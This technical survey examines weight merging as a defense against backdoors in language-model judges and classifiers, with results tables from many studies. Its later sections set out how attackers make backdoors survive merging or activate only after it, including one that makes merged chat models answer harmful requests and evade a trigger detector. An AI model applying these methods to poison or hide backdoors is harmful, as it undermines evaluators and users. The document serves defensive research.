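### How averaging shrinks a backdoor

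Let θ₀ be the weights of a base model and θᵢ the weights of a model that someone fine-tuned from it. The difference between the two, weight by weight, is the fine-tuned model's task vector:

Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

The average of N such models is the base model plus the average of their task vectors:

θ = (1/N) Σ θᵢ = θ₀ + (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolated the part of a task vector that belongs to the backdoor. They trained one image classifier on clean data and another on poisoned data for the same task, then subtracted the clean weights from the poisoned ones. They call this difference, b, the backdoor vector. If one of N models is poisoned, the merged model is

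θ = (average of N clean models) + b/N.

Merging with one clean model therefore halves the backdoor vector, and merging with nine reduces it to a tenth. Models with other backdoors dilute it too. But if k of the N models carry the same backdoor vector, the merged model contains (k/N) · b, so averaging removes nothing if all of them carry it. Averaging also leaves a backdoor in the base model at full strength, because that backdoor is part of θ₀.

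The attack success rate need not fall in proportion to the poisoned judge's weight in the merge, because a verdict changes only when the trigger's effect passes a threshold. Suppose a judge gives a 5 whenever an internal score is above zero. A mediocre answer starts at −4, and the trigger adds 10 in the poisoned judge. If merging shrinks the trigger's effect in exact proportion, merging two models equally gives −4 + 5 = 1, so the answer still gets a 5. Merging three equally gives −4 + 3.3 = −0.7, and the attack fails. In a real network, the trigger's effect may not shrink in proportion, because each layer transforms its input nonlinearly.

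Pawlak and colleagues saw such a steep curve when they added the backdoor vector to a clean image classifier in growing amounts. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed, while attack success rose sharply. They also merged one poisoned classifier with nine clean ones. A proportional fall would have left about 10% attack success, but an ordinary backdoor succeeded only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time. (A backdoor designed to survive merging did far better.)

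*RogueMerge* (2026), which studies attacks on merged language models, gives another reason for steep falls in attack success. When a backdoor must produce an exact text, small errors accumulate as the model writes. If a weakened backdoor gets each of 20 tokens right with probability 0.9, the whole text is right only 12% of the time. This accumulation protects judges less, since the attacker needs only one digit or letter to be right.

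### What the defender needs

Averaging requires models with the same architecture, because every weight needs a counterpart in the other model. They also need a common base. The units within a layer of a network can change places without affecting the output, so two models trained from scratch may do the same job with their units in different orders. Averaging them would mix unrelated units. Fine-tuning from a common base usually keeps the models close enough for their average to work. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, checked this for reward models and found that

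Acc((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) · Acc(θ₁) + λ · Acc(θ₂),

where Acc is accuracy and λ is any weight from 0 to 1. Averaging two such models is thus at least as accurate as picking one of them at random.

This limits the choice of partners. The judges that Tong and colleagues built on Mistral, Qwen and Llama could be used together in one panel, but their weights could not be averaged. Arora and colleagues, who first proposed merging as a defense against backdoors, add that the partners must perform the same task as the poisoned model, so a sentiment classifier must be merged with other sentiment classifiers. This requirement seems less strict for judges, since a pointwise judge, which outputs a number, can be merged successfully with a pairwise judge, which outputs a letter.

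The defender also needs the weights of every model being averaged. If there is no suitable model to merge with the judge, the defender can train one. In *BadJudge*, training a judge on 100,000 examples took about five hours on four graphics cards. But a defender who has trained a judge on data known to be clean can use that judge without merging. Merging is most useful when the defender has several judges from different sources and doesn't know which to trust.

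The base model is always available for merging, but its task vector is zero, so averaging the judge with it halves everything the judge learned, including how to grade.

### Results on text classifiers

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, the film reviews from the ONION experiments. They made one clean model and five poisoned models, each with 20% of its training data poisoned using a different kind of trigger. The rare-word attack, BadNet, inserts one, three or five words from a list that includes "cf". The fifth attack, BITE, works many words associated with the target label into each text. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The last column gives the clean model's rate on the same texts, which is roughly the lowest a defense can reach.

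| Trigger | No merging | With the clean model | All five poisoned models | All six models | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNet) | 100 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntax | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonym swaps | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 93% in every merge. Merging a backdoored model with one clean model, each at a weight of one half, left between 27% and 58% of the backdoor's effect after subtracting the clean model's rate. Merging all six models gave each backdoor a weight of one sixth and left at most 15% of its effect.

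Merging five poisoned models worked better than merging one poisoned model with a clean one, because each backdoor had a weight of one fifth instead of one half. This worked because the models had different triggers. If all five had learned the trigger "cf" from the same dataset, merging them would not have diluted the backdoor.

Merging all six models also worked on news topics, where the average success rate fell from 91.0% to 2.8%, close to the clean model's 2.1%. On offensive posts, the rate fell only from 96.8% to 50.5%, but the clean model already gave the attacker's label to 42.4% of these texts. Merging worked less well on question-answer pairs, where the average success rate was 26.5%, compared with 15.4% for the clean model. The inserted sentence succeeded 28.9% of the time on these pairs, compared with a natural rate of 11.7%.

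The poisoning rate made little difference. With synonym swaps on SST-2, attack success after merging was 26.8% at 1% poisoning and 32.0% at 20%. Two merging methods that are more complex than plain averaging did no better. One weights each parameter by its estimated importance, and the other discards small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down.

A defender may know what task a downloaded model performs without knowing its training data. To simulate this, Arora and colleagues merged the poisoned SST-2 models with clean ones trained on reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. The table again gives attack success rates in percent.

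| Clean partners | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5 | 99.4 | 83.9 |
| Yelp | 84.8 | 72.9 | 71.2 |
| Amazon | 78.0 | 23.9 | 55.6 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8 | 30.5 | 46.0 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8 | 10.5 | 37.6 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3 | 6.2 | 35.6 |
| All three | 13.1 | 5.1 | 30.1 |

Merging with the IMDB model alone hardly reduced attack success, although that model had a weight of one half and IMDB, like SST-2, consists of film reviews. With three partner models, attack success was close to its level after merging all six SST-2 models, except with the syntax trigger. Clean accuracy stayed between 90.8% and 92.0%, one or two points lower than without merging.

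Another experiment suggests why equal weights can give different results. When Arora and colleagues trained the poisoned model for nine passes through the data and its clean partner for only three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time, far more than with other combinations. Longer training generally moves a model further from its base, so the poisoned model probably had the longer task vector and contributed more to the average. The IMDB model may have changed too little to counteract the backdoor, perhaps because IMDB is usually a much smaller dataset than the other two. Averaging N models scales the backdoor vector by 1/N, but this factor doesn't account for the vector's original size or how strongly the partner models counteract it.

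An attacker can exploit this by training longer. Merging all six models reduced the problem. In 200 random combinations of models trained for three, six or nine passes, attack success varied somewhat but generally stayed near the clean model's rate.

Most of these experiments used BERT, which is far smaller than current judges. On Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, merging all six models did slightly better, cutting the success rate of rare-word attacks on SST-2 to 7.0% and 5.0% respectively. Yuan and colleagues found that merging cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in Llama-3-8B from 100% to 0%, but a backdoor designed for merging still worked.

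Arora and colleagues also tested a language model with a backdoor that made it classify texts containing a trigger phrase as positive, for example as harmless, which is close to what a poisoned judge does. Merging this model with one clean model reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model alone. In another test, the backdoor made the model write a certain text, and merging reduced the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 2.0%.

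For the second of these models, the poisoned version was considerably worse than the clean one at ordinary tasks, and the merged version fell in between. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the clean version scored 61.8%, the poisoned one 50.0% and the merged one 55.5%. Merging a good judge with a bad one is therefore likely to produce a judge of middling quality, whether or not it removes the backdoor.

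### Results on poisoned judges

*BadJudge* is the only one of these studies that tested merging on poisoned judges. Merging suited Tong and colleagues because it leaves the candidate text unchanged, which avoids their objection to rewriting. They merged two poisoned judges, one pointwise and one pairwise, by averaging their weights equally. Both were fine-tuned from the same Mistral model. The trigger was always "cf", so the defense remains untested on judges with style or syntax triggers.

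The table gives all six results as percentages. The clean judge is the judge before poisoning. For the pairwise judge, attack success is again the share of comparisons that the attacker's answer wins.

| Judge | Access | Attack success: clean judge | Poisoned judge | Merged judge | Clean accuracy: clean judge | Poisoned judge | Merged judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Web poisoning | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 42.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
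| Pointwise | Malicious annotator | 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 42.5 | 46.2 | 42.5 |
| Pointwise | Poisoned weights | 0 | 93.8 | 0 | 42.5 | 45.0 | 53.8 |
| Pairwise | Web poisoning | 18.8 | 31.2 | 46.2 | 78.8 | 65.0 | 68.8 |
| Pairwise | Malicious annotator | 27.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 68.8 |
| Pairwise | Poisoned weights | 22.5 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 78.8 | 53.8 | 56.2 |

Merging worked very well in the pointwise setting with poisoned weights. None of the 80 answers got a 5 after merging, and the mean score fell from 4.90 to 1.62, close to the clean judge's 1.51. With only 80 answers, the true success rate could still be almost 4%, but that would be far below the 93.8% before merging. For the malicious annotator, the mean fell from 2.96 to 1.60, compared with 1.35 for the clean judge.

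Merging did not reduce the effect of web poisoning in the pointwise setting. The mean score was 2.33 before merging and 2.38 after, about a point above the clean judge's 1.31. The attack success rate doesn't show this because web poisoning raised scores without producing many 5s. Clean accuracy also dropped by 20 points, from 55.0% to 35.0%. Chance would not easily explain a drop that large, but 55.0% was unusually high, and the merged judge is only 7.5 points below the clean one. The merged judge may also have become more generous in general. Tong and colleagues don't give its mean score for answers without "cf", which would show whether it had.

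In the pairwise setting, merging removed only half of the backdoor's effect. After merging, the poisoned judge still preferred the attacker's answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 22.5% before any poisoning. On a leaderboard, the attacker's model would still beat a competitor that should win more than three quarters of their comparisons. The merged judge also did poorly on honest comparisons, agreeing with the reference 56.2% of the time, which is not much better than guessing and over 20 points below the clean judge.

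For web poisoning, the attacker's win rate rose from 31.2% to 46.2% after merging. With 80 comparisons, a 15-point change is about two standard errors, so it could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. For the malicious annotator, the win rate fell to 12.5%, but this is weak evidence for the defense because that attack had not worked on the pairwise judge even before merging. Clean accuracy in that case rose from 43.8% to 68.8%, which is better evidence that merging can repair damage from poisoning.

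Tong and colleagues state in their abstract that merging reduces attack success to "near 0%" while maintaining state-of-the-art performance, and on their conference poster that it eliminates the backdoor. These claims fit the pointwise results in the main text, but the pairwise results in an appendix contradict them.

### Why the two judges may differ

Tong and colleagues say merging works because it dilutes the backdoor. They cite earlier work on merging, in which inputs with a trigger cluster tightly inside a strongly backdoored model and scatter as that model's share of the merge falls. This explanation fits a merge of one poisoned and one clean model, but here both judges had learned to favor the trigger "cf". Averaging two identical backdoor vectors would leave the backdoor at full strength.

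On the poster, they add that training is random, so the two backdoors end up in different weights and averaging blunts both. The measurements of Pawlak and colleagues support this only in part. They compared the directions of ordinary backdoor vectors in image classifiers and found cosine similarities of 0.39 to 0.47, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If two backdoor vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity c, their average keeps a share of

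(1 + c) / 2

of each one in its original direction. For these values that is 69% to 73%, considerably more than half. Backdoor vectors from judges with different output formats may be less similar.

The output format could explain the pointwise result. The pointwise backdoor makes the judge write a 5, while the pairwise backdoor makes it write the letter of the answer that contains "cf". When the merged judge grades a single answer, the pairwise backdoor may have no effect, so merging with the pairwise judge would be much like merging with a clean model. The pointwise backdoor would then be at half strength and have to raise a very weak answer's score to a 5. A pairwise judge has only two options, so a half-strength backdoor may be enough to change the outcome of many comparisons.

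The weaker pairwise result may also have another cause. In experiments on merging clean judges, *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) found that pairwise training affects pointwise grading more than the other way round. If this also holds for backdoors, the pairwise backdoor should survive the merge better.

No one has tested this directly yet. The most informative experiment would merge two pointwise judges that had both learned to give "cf" a 5. If the backdoor survived, the good pointwise result would be due more to mixing formats than to averaging. Merging a poisoned judge with a clean one would show how much a clean judge helps the defender. Merging two poisoned judges is a severe test in one respect, but a defender who downloaded two judges of the same format might face a harder one.

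### Merging judges for accuracy

Developers have a reason to merge judges even if they aren't worried about backdoors. Kim and colleagues wanted one open judge that could both score single answers and compare pairs. They trained a pointwise judge θ_d on the Feedback Collection and a pairwise judge θ_p on a matching set of 200,000 comparisons, then combined them:

θ = α · θ_d + (1 − α) · θ_p

This is the linear version. The final Prometheus 2 models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly drops part of each task vector and scales up the rest. The Prometheus 2 paper compares the merged judge with versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct trained in other ways. The pointwise column gives the average correlation with GPT-4's scores, and the pairwise column the average agreement with human preferences, each over three benchmarks.

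| Judge | Pointwise correlation | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 0.417 | 64.1% |
| Trained on that format only | 0.539 | 72.6% |
| Trained on both formats together | 0.485 | 73.1% |
| Two judges of that format, merged | 0.517 | 72.2% |
| Pointwise and pairwise judges, merged | 0.624 | 73.5% |

The merged judge did best in both formats, with a large improvement in pointwise scoring and a small one in pairwise comparisons. On Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, merging raised pairwise agreement more, from 75.4% to 79.2%, and raised the pointwise correlation from 0.625 to 0.670.

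Merging two judges of the same format, trained with different random seeds, slightly reduced performance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from combining formats rather than from averaging several models. They suggest that scoring and comparing are similar enough for the judges to be merged without harm, but different enough for each judge to add something to the other.

A defender could average the weights of several pointwise judges from different sources. This should lose little accuracy if the judges are about equally good, and it would dilute a backdoor in any one of them. Including a pairwise judge may also improve accuracy. But *BadJudge* used almost the same base model and data, and its merged judges did not consistently improve. Poisoning may have reduced the benefit of combining the two formats, and exact agreement on 80 answers is a cruder measure than a correlation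 over several benchmarks.

The best weight also depended on the format. It was α = 0.5 for pointwise benchmarks and α = 0.3 for pairwise ones. An α of 0.3 gives the pairwise judge 70% of the weight, so if that judge is the poisoned one, the most accurate setting for pairwise benchmarks keeps more of the backdoor than an equal average would. A defender who tunes α on clean text would not notice this.

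Merging can also introduce a backdoor, because a developer who needs a pairwise judge to merge with a clean pointwise one may download a poisoned model. Attackers can also design backdoors to survive merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that still succeeded more than 87.5% of the time when the defender averaged two or three models.

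### Averaged reward models and wrong labels

A second argument for averaging comes from work on reward models. Human preference labels are often inconsistent, and if a reward model memorizes the wrong ones, the model being trained can exploit those errors. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model on the same preference data, varying the order of the examples and slightly changing settings such as the learning rate. They then averaged the models' weights and used the resulting model to provide the reward.

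Their reasoning is that every run learns the real regularities in the data, while each memorizes wrong labels in its own way. In simplified form, the weights of model i are θᵢ = s + eᵢ, where s is what all runs learn and eᵢ is what this run memorized. The average is

θ = s + (1/M) Σ eᵢ,

which keeps s in full and shrinks each eᵢ to 1/M. According to Ramé and colleagues, a panel that averages scores instead of weights still reproduces the memorized errors. They tested their method on summarization. A language model trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by a larger language model. Averaging more models also delayed the point at which training began to exploit the reward.

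Averaging ten judges trained on the same poisoned dataset should leave the backdoor close to full strength. Random wrong labels have nothing in common, so different runs can memorize them differently. A trigger word, however, appears with the same verdict in thousands of examples. Every run can learn that pattern, so it belongs to s, the part that averaging preserves.

A later experiment supports this. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to include the word "AI" in its better answers and omit it from its worse ones whenever the prompt contained "can you". GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did.

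A reward model trained on honest labels still learned to favor answers containing the word "AI". Given two answers with otherwise similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. When Hahm and colleagues used the reward model for reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from about 19% to 100%. They tried remedies that included averaging reward models, but none removed the bias without making the answers worse.

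This is close to the web-poisoning attack in *BadJudge*, where "cf" appeared only in answers that deserved their top scores. A judge trained on such data learns to associate the word with quality, and so does a second judge trained on similar data. That could be why merging failed to lower the attacker's scores after web poisoning, although the tests are too small to establish it. A defender should therefore look first for a merge partner trained on different data. Different random seeds, or even a different output format, do not help if both judges were trained on the same poisoned examples.

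## Backdoors built to survive merging

Merging a poisoned model with one trained on different data dilutes a backdoor that wasn't designed to survive merging. An attacker who expects merging can make the backdoor strong enough to survive the averaging of weights, or hide it so that it appears only afterward. Researchers have demonstrated both with image classifiers, text classifiers and language models. None of the studies described below attacked a judge, and *BadJudge* tested merging on poisoned judges only with ordinary backdoors.

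### Triggers that work at any weight

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, were the first to study backdoors in merged models. They found that in image classifiers, existing backdoors that worked well before merging succeeded less than 20% of the time afterwards. The backdoor disappeared when the poisoned model had a small weight in the merge.

Their solution was a trigger that works whether the weight is small or large. When the weight is close to zero, the merged model is almost clean, and the trigger has to work on it anyway. When the weight is large, the attacker's poisoned model dominates. Between these extremes, the merged model's internal representation of an image moves roughly in a straight line as the weight changes, so a trigger that works at both ends tends to work in between. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. It could also affect tasks that other people's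 models contributed. For example, an attacker who supplied a classifier for everyday objects could make the merged model read a speed-limit sign as a stop sign.

Pawlak and colleagues call such triggers inherent because they exploit a weakness that the base model already has. Inherent triggers worked even when all the merged models were clean. Averaging can't dilute this weakness, just as it can't dilute a backdoor in the base model. The closest equivalent for judges is probably the "master keys" described earlier, nearly empty opening phrases that some judges reward even without a backdoor.

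After one poisoned classifier was merged with nine clean ones for the same task, the BadMerging attack succeeded 27.3% and 84.0% of the time on the image datasets CIFAR100 and ImageNet100, respectively. Pawlak and colleagues then strengthened the attack by combining several backdoor vectors and keeping only the weight changes that had the same direction in all of them. This raised the success rates to 97.2% and almost 100%, with no visible loss of accuracy on normal images. The same method raised an ordinary backdoor's success rates from at most 0.3% to 12.2% and 29.5%, though these last two figures varied a lot between runs.

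### Enlarging the backdoor

An attacker can also offset the dilution in advance. In the earlier example, merging three models left the judge's internal score at −4 + 3.3 = −0.7, too low for a 5. If the attacker doubles the backdoor vector before uploading the judge, the same merge gives −4 + 6.7 = 2.7, and the answer gets a 5. The defender would need to average at least five models instead of three.

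Enlarging a backdoor this way can damage the rest of the model. *LoBAM* (2024) describes an attack on image models that combines the weights of a malicious and a benign model to amplify the parts that matter for the attack. Yuan and colleagues tried it on language models and compared it with their own attack, Merge Hijacking. Merge Hijacking first trains the backdoor on several unrelated tasks so that it does not depend on any one of them. It then removes much of the noise from the backdoor vector, enlarges what is left and trains the model on its intended task.

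The table shows their results on Llama-3-8B, in percent, for merges of one uploaded model with two clean ones. The three tasks are the same as in their paraphrasing experiment. The uploaded model was advertised for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Uploaded model | Uploaded model's accuracy before merging | Attack success after merging | Accuracy after merging: same meaning | Answers question | Hateful |
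|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.8 | – | 77.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary backdoor | 77.2 | 0 | 68.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| BadMerging | 54.6 | 0 | 67.0 | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| LoBAM, weaker amplification | 6.0 | 0–0.4 | 54.6 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| LoBAM, stronger amplification | 0 | 100 | 50.6 | 71.8 | 60.8 |
| Merge Hijacking | 80.8 | 100 | 74.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

LoBAM survived merging only at a strength that made the uploaded model useless at its own task, so anyone who tested it would notice. With Merge Hijacking, the uploaded model was exactly as accurate as a clean one, and the merged model lost 3.4 points on one task and at most one point on the others. The 0% for BadMerging is not a fair test of that attack, because Yuan and colleagues left out the step that optimizes the trigger.

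Merge Hijacking also worked against more complex merging methods, which discard or rescale some of the weight changes. Across four methods, its lowest success rate was 91.8% on Llama-3-8B and 89.2% on Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. Word triggers worked best. On Llama, attacks triggered by an inserted sentence succeeded about 87% of the time, and those triggered by an unusual sentence structure succeeded about 78% of the time.

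The malicious model's share of the merge still matters. When Yuan and colleagues varied this share in a merge of three models, the attack mostly failed at very low shares but had a high success rate at 20%, well below the one-third share it would have in an equal merge. The success rate also stayed at 100% as they increased the number of merged models from two to six. A defender could lower the share further, but the merge would then also lose the malicious model's benefit on its own task, leaving little reason to include it.

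Merges with models published by other developers were harder to attack. When the partners were two models trained for mathematics, one of them from Nvidia, the attack's success rate fell to 81.2% on sentence pairs and 76.8% on mathematics problems. The weights of these partners probably differed more from the base model's than those of the small partners in the main experiment did. Yuan and colleagues also merged two malicious models with different triggers, but the success rates they report for this test are probably a copying error, because they are identical to the clean accuracies in another of their tables.

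Fine-pruning trains a model briefly on clean data and then deletes some of its weights. Yuan and colleagues used 100 clean examples per task and removed 20% of the weights, but the attack still succeeded every time. Another defense, CleanGen, compares each token the model is about to write with a reference model's prediction and replaces suspicious tokens. It cut attack success to 0%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell to between 57% and 65%.

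CleanGen did much worse when the attacker's target was a wrong label instead of the word "merging". The attack then succeeded about 96% of the time without CleanGen and 70% to 72% of the time with it. A wrong label is harder to recognize than "merging" because it looks like any other label, and a score of 5 from a poisoned judge would look just as ordinary.

*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of attacks on merged language models, covering more than 170 models across six merging algorithms. Its attack outperformed existing ones on four kinds of threat and resisted standard defenses.

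### Backdoors that appear only after merging

A strengthened backdoor is active in the uploaded model, so a defender who guesses the trigger can detect the backdoor before merging. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, avoided this with MergeBackdoor, which trains several models together so that the trigger has no effect on any of them alone but activates the backdoor once they are merged.

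Merging models that each show no response to a trigger can produce one that responds to it, because a network's layers multiply each other's effects, so averaging the weights doesn't simply average the trigger's effect. Suppose that effect is u · v, where u is how strongly an early layer detects the trigger and v is how strongly a later layer acts on that detection. Model A has u = 2 and v = 0, so it detects the trigger but doesn't act on it. Model B has u = 0 and v = 2, so it would act on a detection but never detects the trigger. The effect is zero in both models. Averaging their weights gives u = 1 and v = 1, so the merged model has an effect of 1.

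Wang and colleagues tested MergeBackdoor on image classifiers, BERT and two language models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, using 12 datasets. The attack succeeded no more often than random guessing before merging, but close to 100% of the time afterward. They also report that the backdoor kept working when they merged in more models.

The attacker has to get at least two models into the same merge. This is not easy with strangers' models, but it could be quite easy with judges, because the attacker could publish a matching pair, like the two behind Prometheus 2, and recommend merging them.

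*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* removes the need for a second malicious model. Its attack, SMOKE, targets chat models that refuse harmful requests. If θ_adv is the uploaded model and ν the change in its weights that merging causes, the merged model is

θ_adv + ν.

The attacker wants θ_adv to refuse a harmful request even when it contains the trigger, and the merged model θ_adv + ν to comply. Suppose ν is never longer than ρ. Merging then can't move a model across the boundary between refusing and complying if it starts more than ρ away, so the attacker has to place θ_adv within ρ of the boundary. The attacker doesn't know the other models, so SMOKE trains θ_adv against simulated merges, chosen to make the backdoor as hard as possible to activate.

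The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B. Before merging, the uploaded models refused all 120 harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. After merging with one or two other models, they complied with 86% to 96% of requests that contained the trigger, and with at most 18% of those that did not. Any answer without typical refusal phrases counted as compliance. When GPT-5.4 checked whether the answers were harmful, the rate with the trigger was 72% to 86%.

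The attack depends heavily on the weight the defender gives each model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered. At full weight, the defender adds all the task vectors without scaling them down.

| Models merged | Equal average, with trigger | Full weight, with trigger | Full weight, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7 | 95.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 95.0 | 0 |
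| 5 | 4.2 | 95.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 95.0 | 24.2 |
| 7 | 0 | 93.3 | 92.5 |

When models are averaged equally, the attack works with up to three models and mostly fails with four or more. At full weight, adding more models doesn't weaken the attack, so the defender's protection comes from the low weight rather than the number of models. (With seven models at full weight, the merged model answers nearly every harmful request with or without the trigger.) The researchers suggest that an attacker could enlarge the important parameters to compensate for a low share. Merge Hijacking, which does something similar, still worked at a share of 20%, so averaging five models may not always be enough.

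### Checking each model before merging

A defender who tests each model separately and merges those that pass will miss these backdoors. Even knowing the trigger would not help, because the uploaded model behaves correctly when the trigger appears. The SMOKE experiments tested BEAT, the detector from *Probe before You Talk*, which is designed to flag inputs that contain a trigger. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks an input with the trigger as more suspicious than one without, so guessing gives 50%. BEAT's AUROC was 50% to 57% on the uploaded models and 94% to 100% on the merged models.

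Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the merged model. This is good advice, but the check is harder than the BEAT result suggests. BEAT examines inputs one at a time, and half of the test inputs contained the trigger. A defender testing the merged model before release doesn't know the trigger, and the backdoor stays inactive without it. BEAT is thus more useful for monitoring a merged model in use than for approving it beforehand.

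The malicious model may even score higher on ordinary quality tests. The SMOKE model for Llama, which the attacker advertises as a safety specialist, scored 100% on a safety benchmark, compared with 71% for the base model. Adding it to a merge raised the merged model's safety score from 74% to 83% but lowered its coding score from 78% to 72%.

Placing a model so close to the boundary has a drawback for the attacker, because changes other than merging can also push it across. Storing the Llama model's weights with only eight bits each, a common way to save memory, made it answer 92% of harmful requests with the trigger and 73% without it. A defender could notice the 73% rate without knowing the trigger. To check a judge, a defender could compare its scores on ordinary answers before and after such compression and investigate large changes. But this is only one result, and brief training on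 1,000 ordinary instructions did not activate the backdoor.

A defender can also treat the models without first detecting a backdoor. The next table gives SMOKE's success rate on Qwen, in percent, after three such treatments. Pruning deletes the smallest weights, fine-tuning trains the model on 200 examples of safe behavior, and CROW trains it to keep its internal activations consistent from layer to layer. The three merging methods are adding the task vectors; TIES, which also resolves conflicts between them; and DARE, a variant of which produced Prometheus 2.

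| Treatment | Before merging: addition | TIES | DARE | After merging: addition | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Pruning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 81.7 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| CROW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.2 | 0 |

Pruning and CROW worked best on the uploaded model, before merging. Fine-tuning did not help before merging and even activated the backdoor in the uploaded model, but after merging it was the only treatment that helped with all three methods. Pruning did not work against Merge Hijacking, so the good results here may depend on how precisely SMOKE has to position its weights.

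Some attacks of this kind may not need a trigger. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created models that are harmless individually but produce a severely misaligned model when merged. A judge damaged this broadly by merging would be easier to catch than one with a trigger, because it would score ordinary test answers wrongly.

### Subtracting a known backdoor

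If adding a backdoor vector creates a backdoor, subtracting one might remove it. The defender doesn't have the attacker's vector but can make a similar one. Pawlak and colleagues made a known backdoor vector b_k with a trigger of their own, such as a white square, and subtracted it from the merged model:

θ′ = θ − μ · b_k

Here μ controls the strength of the correction, which removes the attacker's backdoor only to the extent that the two vectors point the same way. Pawlak and colleagues had reason to expect some similarity, because backdoor vectors from BadMerging resembled each other more than clean models' task vectors did.

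The table shows results, in percent, for merging one poisoned image classifier with nine clean ones. The strengthened version combines several backdoor vectors.

| Attack and dataset | Attack success, no defense | White square subtracted | Second known trigger subtracted | Clean accuracy: no defense → square → second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 16.6 | 89.7 → 89.6 → 89.6 |
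| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 65.3 | 85.9 → 85.5 → 85.6 |
| Strengthened, CIFAR100 | 97.2 | 94.7 | 89.2 | 89.7 → 89.6 → 89.5 |
| Strengthened, ImageNet100 | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 85.8 → 85.5 → 85.6 |

The defense lowers accuracy by less than half a point, but it removes at most about 40% of the attack's success and barely affects the strengthened version. Pawlak and colleagues describe it as effective even against unknown backdoors, which is too generous given these numbers.

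Subtracting a backdoor vector might work somewhat better on judges. Pawlak and colleagues found that one backdoor vector affects another less when their target classes differ, and attackers who want to inflate scores all target the top score. A defender could train one judge to give a 5 whenever it sees "cf" and another on clean data, then subtract the difference between their weights from a merged judge. But part of that difference may be a general tendency to give 5s, in which case honest answers would lose points too.

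### Merging in a model trained against backdoors

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, criticize this kind of subtraction because the weights that carry a backdoor also do useful work. They instead train an additional model to resist backdoors and merge it with the suspect one. If Δ_m is the task vector of the merged model and Δ_a that of the additional model, the result is

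θ′ = θ₀ + (1 − α)Δ_m + αΔ_a,

with α between 0 and 1. The defender needs a set of clean examples but not the trigger. Training adds artificial disturbances that should affect the merged model much as a trigger would, and teaches the additional model to give the right answer anyway.

The method relies on the same near-linear behavior that BadMerging exploits. If f(θ) is the internal representation that a model with weights θ computes for an input, then for two models fine-tuned from the same base,

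f((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) ≈ (1 − α)f(θ₁) + αf(θ₂).

Zhu and colleagues prove that the error of this approximation is at most

α(1 − α) · H · ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² / 2,

where H limits how sharply f curves between the two models. The error can be four times as large if the models are twice as far apart, and the limit is highest at α = 0.5. Choosing α closer to 0 or 1 makes the prediction more reliable, but a low α leaves most of the backdoor in place and a high one discards most of the merged model. Zhu and colleagues therefore also train the additional model to keep the curvature low along the whole path.

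They report strong protection and stable accuracy, whether they train all the weights or only a small set of added ones. Their method represents the disturbances as learned visual prompts, so it would need adapting for text. A text version could put learned vectors in front of the candidate text instead. A defender would also need answers with trustworthy scores, though perhaps fewer than for training a judge from scratch.

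*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) proposes an earlier defense, also for image classifiers, that restricts the merged weights to regions less susceptible to backdoors.

### What would carry over to judges

Merge Hijacking should be able to make a pointwise judge give its top score. The attack worked with wrong labels, so its target can be a normal output. A 5 may even be easier to produce than a word like "merging", because the judge already gives 5s to good answers. A pairwise judge is a little different because the winning letter depends on which answer contains the trigger. But wrong labels also depend on the input, and the attack succeeded with them about 96% of the time.

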